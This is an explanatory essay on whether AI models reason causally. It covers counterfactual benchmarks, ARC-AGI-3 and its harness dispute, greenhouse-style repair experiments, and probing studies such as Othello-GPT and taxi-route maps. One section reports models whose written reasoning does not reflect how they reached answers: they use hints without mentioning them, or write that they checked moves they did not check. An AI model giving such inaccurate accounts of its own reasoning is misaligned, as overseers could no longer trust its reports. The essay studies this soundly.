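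Lin and colleagues tested small open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, most of the models were correct more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, most were consistent more often than correct. The test doesn't measure causal reasoning very directly, because the model writes all three answers in one go and can copy the first as the third. A model that ignored both changes would also pass. The researchers warn that training a model to be consistent in this way may teach it to copy. Still, accuracy on problems with altered assumptions improved when they repeated the process until the first and third answers matched.

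*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 220 much more open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so a grading system scores the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into a network of causes and effects and checks whether the answer supports every link. The system then grades the answer against requirements written for that question, such as respecting the premise and covering the main mechanisms, and averages the two scores.

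GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. The most common fault in every model's low-scoring answers was claiming a consequence without explaining how it would come about. Low-scoring answers also drifted back towards the real world, in 14.5% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning.

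The scores are difficult to interpret because there are no human scores to compare them with. Historians asked about a world without smartphones would leave gaps too, and we don't know whether they would score 60 or 95. Half of the score depends on whether the text supports each link, not on whether the link is true. The grader and the top-scoring model are both OpenAI models, although the grades correlated well with those of human raters (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the raters). The questions also came from public websites such as Quora and an alternate-history forum, so models may have read discussions of them.

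The test does show that leading models of 2026 leave out causal steps when a question doesn't spell out which variables matter. They score much lower on it than on CLadder, where the question supplies the graph. But the two tests measure such different things that we can't infer from the gap how much worse the reasoning is.

### Whether written steps show how a model got its answer

The steps that a reasoning model writes contribute to its answer in one sense, since models score higher on CLadder overall when they can reason before answering. But the steps may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers damaged or removed some of the steps and the final answer often stayed the same. They also cite a 2025 paper from Anthropic, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", in which researchers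 slipped hints into questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In the experiments with letters, models could write correct steps and still give the wrong answer, or the reverse. In one experiment, models trained on three of the four combinations of replacing and moving letters were tested on the fourth, moving twice. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but nearly always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models were following the most similar combination they had learned. In another experiment, models were trained only to replace letters and then move them. When they had to move first and then replace, they always gave the right answer but never the right steps.

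The researchers call this second case unfaithful, but the steps may accurately describe what the models did. If the models replaced the letters first, as in training, they would write OVEQ where the question required IRDB, and they would still end up with VEQO, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. To find out whether the steps reflect what produced the answer, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the network.

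Written checks can be just as unreliable. Apple's researchers published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at River Crossing with only two pairs. The model rejected several legal moves as violations, then left an actor with the other actor's agent, and concluded that nobody had broken the rule. It wasn't reliably checking moves against the rule. It wrote what someone who had checked would write, which is perhaps the closest these experiments come to a plain case of simulated reasoning.

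None of this shows that a model lacks a method, since people also give confident but inaccurate explanations of their own choices. But it does mean that a chain of steps, whether convincing or muddled, is weak evidence of whether the model reasoned its way to the answer.

### Would simulated reasoning be good enough?

Some critics would say that a model was only simulating reasoning even if it gave the right answers to every altered problem, at any length and under any rules. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for this view in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together replies that a native speaker would find sensible, though he understands neither the questions nor the replies. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded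 that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Searle said that his opponents were confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he thought a computer could likewise simulate a mind without having one.

The usual reply is that simulating some processes produces the same result as carrying them out. Simulated rain gets nothing wet, but a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 25 and 36 really does get 61. Reasoning seems to be more like addition, at least in its products. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, and a treatment plan that works in a new ward helps the patients there even if the reasoning behind it was simulated. The simulation might still lack understanding, which was Searle's concern, or the experience of following the argument.

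Searle's argument doesn't dispute what a machine can do, because it assumes that the room's replies are perfect. When Shojaee and colleagues appeal to the Chinese room to explain why they didn't allow programs, they confuse a complaint about understanding with one about performance. Searle's room would still solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. A model's performance is therefore not evidence for or against his view. If he was right, a machine could in principle surpass every human scientist without understanding anything. Superintelligence would then not require causal understanding in his sense, and the argument that today's systems can't become superintelligent would lose its first premise.

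Ned Block, another philosopher, made a related point in 1981 without relying on the idea of understanding. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. It would talk as intelligently as a person, but only by looking up replies that its programmers had written. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour itself.

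Block needed such a machine only to be conceivable, and it could not actually be built. If there are 10 sensible ways to continue at each word, there are 10^100 sensible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real system that handles that much variety must compute most of its replies. Pearl's point about the number of possible interventions works the same way.

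So Block's example gives us no reason to doubt a real system that passes a wide range of new tests. How the system works matters more when the tests are few, because a stored table and a general method can agree on every question an examiner has time to ask, then give different answers to the next one. Altered problems can reveal this difference in capability.

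## Tests in which the system must experiment for itself

In an interactive test, the system has to get the facts it needs for itself, whereas written questions, even altered ones, usually supply them. In a world it can't have read about, the system chooses an intervention, sees what happens, revises its ideas and chooses again. Such tests measure the third kind of causal understanding, discovering new causes by experiment.

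*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. A log shows that payment comes before shipment. Payment may authorise shipment, it may act through the inventory system, or a hidden trigger may set off both. A longer log won't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that watching the two machines didn't. But an agent can block a payment and see whether the parcel still leaves. If it does, payment didn't release it. If it doesn't, the agent can block the payment again while keeping the inventory record unchanged, to test whether payment acts through the inventory system.

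### Choosing an informative experiment

Child psychologists study this kind of learning with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The child can't tell by looking which objects are blickets and has to try them out.

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and we know that some combination of them lights up the machine. Some machines need only one blicket and others need at least two, so there are 11 possible explanations. If one blicket is enough, the blickets could be any of seven sets of objects (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC or ABC). If the machine needs two, they could be any of four (AB, AC, BC or ABC).

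| Objects on the machine | Result | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | lights | 11 |
| A | dark | 7 |
| A and B | lights | 4 |
| B | dark | 2 |
| A and C | dark | 1 |

The first trial is useless, because all 11 explanations predict that the machine will light. In the second, four explanations predict light and seven predict darkness. The machine stays dark, which rules out the four. The third trial splits the remaining seven into four and three, leaving four, and the fourth splits those evenly, leaving two. Under both remaining explanations, the machine needs two blickets to light, and A and B are blickets, but C is a blicket under only one. Trying C alone would not distinguish them, because both predict darkness. Trying A and C together does. The machine stays dark, so C is not a blicket.

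Someone who tried each of the three objects separately would never see the machine light up. They could infer that it needs two blickets, but not which two. Lampinen and colleagues' agent, which learned by imitation to change one variable at a time, would have the same problem. A good experimenter has to notice when a routine can no longer distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### Games without instructions

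The best-known interactive test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet designed the two earlier versions, which consist of static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a new kind of test was needed because models had apparently trained on so many similar puzzles that they no longer had to adapt much. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC.

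ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and in later levels the player has to combine what it has learned.

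A player can't get far by luck, because the designers required every level after the first to remain unbeaten by a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps. They also rejected games as too similar if one program could solve two of them and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player needs to finish each level with the number people need. Thinking or using tools between moves does not affect the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline as the median number of actions among those who completed the level.

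The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people without special training solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Players who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but we should expect the average to fall below 100% when the standard is a typical successful player.

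### How the scores rose

At first, models could hardly play. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score at launch, 0.50%, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Two weeks later, ARC Prize reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model had scored 30.16% and completed five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that models had by then solved six of the 25 public games.

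GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several more models above 97% since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the news site Paktechstan, gives the lower scores that three of them got on the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
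|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

So even the Standard scores rose from half a percent to 81% in about eight months. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scores only 2.82% on the games, although it solves 61.3% of the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Working out a rule from given examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can collect useful examples for itself.

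### Why one model has two scores

OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. When it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games, it found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with less and less of its history available.

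OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material rather than lose it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

In September, ARC Prize published results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning effort set to none.

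With the effort set to none, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that lost reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. Much of the benefit may come from having a better record of the game itself.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The adapter supplies memory, which human players also have, but it contains no rules or strategies for the games, so it doesn't explain the score in the way the headline suggests. The adapter score is therefore the fairer comparison with people when judging whether a system can work out an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and it also measures whether a model can choose what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future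 AGI should succeed under the Standard conditions too.

GPT-6 Astra's low action counts are strong evidence that it learned the games quickly. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. But action counts leave out the cost of computing. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

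### The mistakes of earlier models

Before these results, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth, that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two actions, so it scored zero.

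The models also mistook objects in new games for parts of Tetris, Frogger, Pong or other older games, and then wasted moves testing whether those games' rules applied. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

Winning a level could reinforce a false theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough to beat anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. A scientist can make the same mistake when a prediction comes true for the wrong reason. The remedy is to run an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results, as with A and C on the blicket machine.

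Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* connected these failures with the criticism that AI systems rely on correlations instead of building causal models. That criticism fairly described many of the runs, but the harness may also have contributed to the failures. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning is likely to reopen questions it has already settled. OpenAI found similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of it to the harness.

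The best later models no longer make these mistakes often enough to stop them, at least when they have the memory features. A player who misunderstood a game's central rule could beat an easy first level, but would be very unlikely to finish nearly all the later ones in fewer moves than people need. The Standard scores are consistent with more errors, but don't show which ones. The many models that still score below 10% may be making the same mistakes as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, or different ones.

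GPT-6 Astra also kept very different notes, using its own compact notation to record which control performed which operation, where each object was, and the order of its planned moves. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. This is direct evidence of a causal model, since the programs predict the results of actions and GPT-6 Astra corrects them when they are wrong. That causal model is partly in the notes and code, and may not be in the network.

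Developers may have trained newer models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation's paper describes how they could do this with the earlier puzzles, by generating tasks, solving them, checking the solutions and training on the successful reasoning. A model trained this way would still have to discover the rules of an unpublished game, but it could learn habits that suit this kind of game and don't help much in a laboratory. According to Faisal, the winning entry in ARC Prize's competition for outside teams scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with open-source software that runs offline. If a system built for the contest can do so well, a high score doesn't require general intelligence.

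### Hidden automata and altered laws

Other tests use worlds that are easier to describe mathematically. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can identify a hidden finite automaton, an imaginary machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads a string of symbols one at a time, changing state according to fixed rules, and then accepts or rejects the string. An agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete description of the machine and ask whether it is right.

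Suppose the hidden machine accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The strings "1" and "11" leave it in different states, although it rejects both. An agent can discover this by adding another 1 to each, because the machine rejects "11" but accepts "111". The agent then knows that the machine has at least three states. A good query tests an ending that the machine accepts after one string but rejects after another that had seemed equivalent.

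Menaged and colleagues found that performance fell sharply as the machines got larger. Reasoning models did much better than other models, but they still chose poor queries, failed to combine results and proposed descriptions that didn't fit the evidence. They were far less robust and efficient than classic algorithms for the task.

The agents may still be able to discover things even though they lost to those algorithms, which are made only for finite automata and would probably beat people too. The sharp decline is more troubling, because a model that had found a general method should be able to apply it to a somewhat larger machine, given enough queries. The decline resembles the collapse on longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and an agent might avoid it the same way, by writing and running programs. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra.

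In PhysGym and NewtonBench, the hidden rules are physical laws, which agents try to recover by probing simulated environments. A designer can alter a familiar law so that a model can't simply answer from memory. Suppose the attraction between two bodies falls with the cube of their distance instead of the square. If an agent measures a force of 8 units at distance 1, it learns nothing about the exponent, because 1 to any power is 1. At distance 2, Newton's law predicts 2 units and the altered law predicts 1, so a second measurement there distinguishes them. To recover the altered law, the agent has to take measurements that could contradict the familiar one and accept the results when they do.

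Agents don't always use the results of their experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gupta and others in which language model agents chose gene and molecule experiments. Scrambling the feedback made little difference to their performance, which suggests they relied mostly on what they already knew. This check is easy to run and would be worth adding to other tests in which prior knowledge could help.

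### Repairing a faulty system in fifteen experiments

Chen and colleagues' own test comes closer to practical research. It puts an agent in charge of a greenhouse, a data centre, a hospital ward or another system whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 26 measurements. Some controls act on the cause, some only relieve the symptoms, and others do nothing or cause harm. The names are realistic, but the program assigns the causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on knowing how greenhouses work.

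The agent can run up to 15 experiments. It can record 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the data. It then recommends a fix and says what caused the problem. The fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement. A system counts as solved only if the fix passes and the agent's explanation of the cause is mostly right.

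GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models each solved less than 4%. The next table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix, whether or not they explained it correctly.

| What makes the system misleading | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
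| The cause responds to only one setting | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records include only some units | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A control works only at a middling dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
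| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from six systems of each kind, with three runs on each, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. The drop in the last two rows is much too large to be due to chance. The systems in those rows need more than one repair. An agent that finds one of two causes and stops may restore much of the output and still fail, so the scores understate what the agents learned. But they show that the agents rarely kept looking once they had a partial explanation.

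Because every experiment runs on a known causal model, Chen and colleagues could see where investigations went wrong. Most open models tested an effective control by itself in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. When an agent tried a working fix, it almost always recommended it, so the leading models mainly struggled with choosing the next experiment rather than recognising success. Opus 4.7 had a similar problem in the paint game, where it knew what each key did but never put the two together.

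Some successful repairs came with a poor explanation. Across the nine kinds of system, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in about 53% of runs, ten percentage points more than it solved in full. Opus 5.5 fixed roughly twice as many systems as it solved in full. The simulated organisms that Claude Opus 4.6 cured without a correct diagnosis are an earlier example. A working fix may be enough for a broken greenhouse, but in science the explanation is often the goal, and a wrong one will mislead whoever plans the next experiment.

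A second set of tasks shows that answering a question is much easier than finding the right one to ask. When the task named the cause and effect to compare, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of questions correctly, though it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, was the best model at repairs but got only 62% of these questions right in a setup that split the work into separate stages. On a harder set, it scored 41% in that setup and 77% in a simpler one, so the setup probably explains part of its poor result.

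Limited memory may also lower the repair scores. Between turns, agents keep only their notes and what they can recompute from the stored data, much as on ARC Prize's Standard harness. Chen and colleagues found that keeping track of evidence matters for some models. Running the test with the providers' own memory features would show how much of the difficulty comes from forgetting and how much from choosing experiments poorly.

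### How these worlds differ from science

These results count against the claim that systems trained like today's can't discover causes by experiment. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best of these systems discover them faster than most people do. The claim is now plausible only for harder worlds, and its supporters need to explain what makes a world too hard.

Noise and confounding seem to make these tests harder. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one observation can refute a theory, and the player knows it has won when a level ends. In Chen and colleagues' systems, results vary from batch to batch, the records can be misleading, and the agent never sees the real objective. GPT-6 Astra does much worse on these systems than on the games, although the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute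 the whole drop to noise.

Both tests also give the agent its possible actions, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiment did, whereas a biologist may have to invent an instrument to measure the relevant variable. The games' designers made sure that people could solve them in about 20 minutes, but nobody knows in advance whether an open scientific problem has a solution or how long it will take to find.

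A badly chosen experiment also does less damage in these worlds than in real research. An agent that wastes three moves in a game loses a little of its score, while a team that runs the wrong clinical trial can lose years. However, researchers can know for certain what there was to find only in a simulated world with a hidden cause. According to Faisal, the next version, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on tasks that require new ideas, and ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027.

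## What is found inside predictive models

A system can act as though it had a causal model without storing one, like the agent that kept only the threshold for its bet. Researchers can look inside a system to find out what it has stored. They have mostly studied small networks that learn to predict sequences from a simple world, such as a board game or a street map, because researchers know what a correct model of that world would contain.

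### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from its input and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small program trained to work out some fact from these numbers. Suppose a network predicts from hospital notes which patients will recover. Researchers can record its activations for thousands of patients, train a probe on some of them to tell severe cases from mild ones, and test it on the rest. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about severity.

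But the network may not use that information. The notes also contain surnames, which a probe might extract just as well, though they have no bearing on recovery. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

A better test than probing is to change the activations until the probe reads "mild" instead of "severe", let the network finish, and see whether the predicted chance of recovery rises as a causal model predicts. Changing the surname should not affect the prediction. Probing belongs on the first level of Pearl's ladder and intervening on the second, so intervening gives stronger evidence for the same reason that a trial gives stronger evidence than hospital records.

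### The Othello board

The best-known example uses Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no description of the rules or the board.

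Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move in games of Othello. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of the same kind on an untrained network. Next, they edited the activations to change one disc and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. On boards that no legal game can produce, where it can't have memorised the moves, it averaged only 0.06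 errors.

Simple probes, which add up the activations with fixed weights, got more than 20% of squares wrong. This left some doubt about whether the more complicated probe was partly working out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed much of that doubt by changing the labels. A simple probe was right about 75% of the time when it labelled pieces "black" or "white", but 99.6% of the time when it labelled them "mine" or "yours". That makes sense because, with the second set of labels, the same rule gives the legal moves for both players. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test on seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and also concluded that they learn the board.

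However, the internal board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

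### A street map that looks wrong

Predicting legal moves can be a very easy test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, without keeping track of anything, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

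They proposed a harder test, in which a model should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same place. They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with distances varied to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all of the models' turns were legal, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But the models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after another that ended at the same intersection with the same destination.

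The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much better. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when it had a 1% chance at each turn of being forced to take the legal turn it had given the lowest probability.

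*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of these models and found that the random-walk model had an accurate map after all. The table combines results from both studies.

| Trained on | Intersections a probe can identify | Next intersections recovered | Same-place test (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, 10% forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.10 | 6% |
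| Shortest routes with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 0.50 | 100% |

The first column counts an intersection only if the probe identifies it at least 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues used a different probe, which identified the current intersection over 90% of the time on average in all three models, so the results depend on the probe and threshold.

Beckmann and colleagues also edited the random-walk model's activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that was right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of tests when the edit used a random intersection. They found that the model also represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns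 but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations.

The model went wrong because it lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the current intersection weakens late in a long journey when the destination is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then replace it, and the model chooses a street that exists elsewhere but not at its current position. Such cases were rare in training because journeys there typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test.

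When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This shows that the map is usable, but the researchers had to give the model its location, and it still failed on many detours. In practice, a model that has a good map but fails to use it is no more reliable than one with a bad map, though it needs a different remedy.

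The reply doesn't hold for the models trained on shortest routes, which performed very well on the task they had learned but still had poor maps.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The contrast between predicting and explaining is even sharper in astronomy. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². His law also covers situations that Kepler's doesn't. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would never return, but someone who knew only that planets move in ellipses would expect it to keep orbiting.

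Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the forces acting on planets. If it had already learned Newton's law, it should have been able to predict the remaining forces, but it predicted them poorly.

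They also used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), the force doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the predictions of a simple learner given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses.

This is good evidence that the network didn't build on Newton's law when it learned a new task. The reason is less clear. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn which ones were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances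 or the forces that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training. In networks that received the last 100 positions, a probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but these networks still didn't represent the force precisely. Networks that received only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

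Two positions are too few to identify an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet that moves from 10 to 12 along one axis will reach 14 at the next step if nothing pulls on it, or 13 if the Sun's pull shortens that step by 1. To predict 13 from only the 10 and the 12, a network has to calculate the Sun's effect, so it has to learn about the force.

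The networks that learned Kepler's ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour them over the networks that learned Newton's force law. The researchers got a network to learn Newton's law by limiting it to two positions, which they chose because they already knew the law's form. An automated scientist investigating unknown physics wouldn't know the form of the law in advance.

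Even the Newtonian result is limited. All the simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the networks could learn how the force varies with distance but not how it varies with mass. They would have had no basis for predicting what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass. The evidence also comes from probes, which show that the force is present in the activations but not that the network uses it as Newton's law requires.

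### Improbable and impossible events

Large language models are harder to examine, because no one can write down a complete and correct model of everything they have read about. Researchers can still look inside them for particular distinctions, such as the one between improbable and impossible events, which matters for causal reasoning. Opening a tin with a sword is improbable, but opening it with a whisper is impossible. Both are rare in text, so a model that had learned only how often things are mentioned might not separate them.

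*Shades of Zero* (2025) found that the probabilities language models give to sentences separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events (such as opening a tin with a Tuesday). In OLMo-7B, an open model, the distinction between improbable and impossible events seemed to emerge later in training than the others. Young children also find that distinction difficult.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) subtracted models' activations for one kind of event from those for another to find a direction that separates the two. These directions distinguished the kinds of event better than the models' output probabilities did, and reflected how people sort the same events. The models therefore contain information about what is possible that their outputs only partly show.

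That is far from a causal model of tins and swords, because a model could learn that whispers don't open things without representing anything about metal or force. A model also may not use a representation it has. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others in which language models formed representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

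### Video that looks right

Video generators also learn by predicting, and their output makes it easy to see that a video can look realistic while its physics is wrong. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) gives a generator a picture and an instruction, such as a picture of an apple on a branch and an instruction to show it dropping, and checks whether the video reaches the right outcome in a plausible way. Its 436 cases cover physical events, human activities, logic, and information such as diagrams. Its ranking of generators correlated closely with human preferences (0.955).

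According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score, 39.8, and no open model scored above 17.9. Google's Veo 3.1-Fast scored 55.0 on world knowledge, which includes physics, but it still showed dominoes falling in a way that real ones couldn't. Logic was the hardest category for every generator.

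The generator might represent the fall correctly and draw it badly, so a bad video doesn't prove that its model of physics is bad, just as the taxi's illegal turns didn't prove that its map was bad. However, The Decoder reports that open generators improved the most when the prompt spelled out each step of what should happen. If they can draw the events once someone describes them, at least part of their difficulty is in predicting what comes next.

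### Predicting without the pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks predicting every pixel is the wrong task. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, most of the pixels that change may belong to the leaves, whose exact movements are unpredictable and don't affect the ball. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves.

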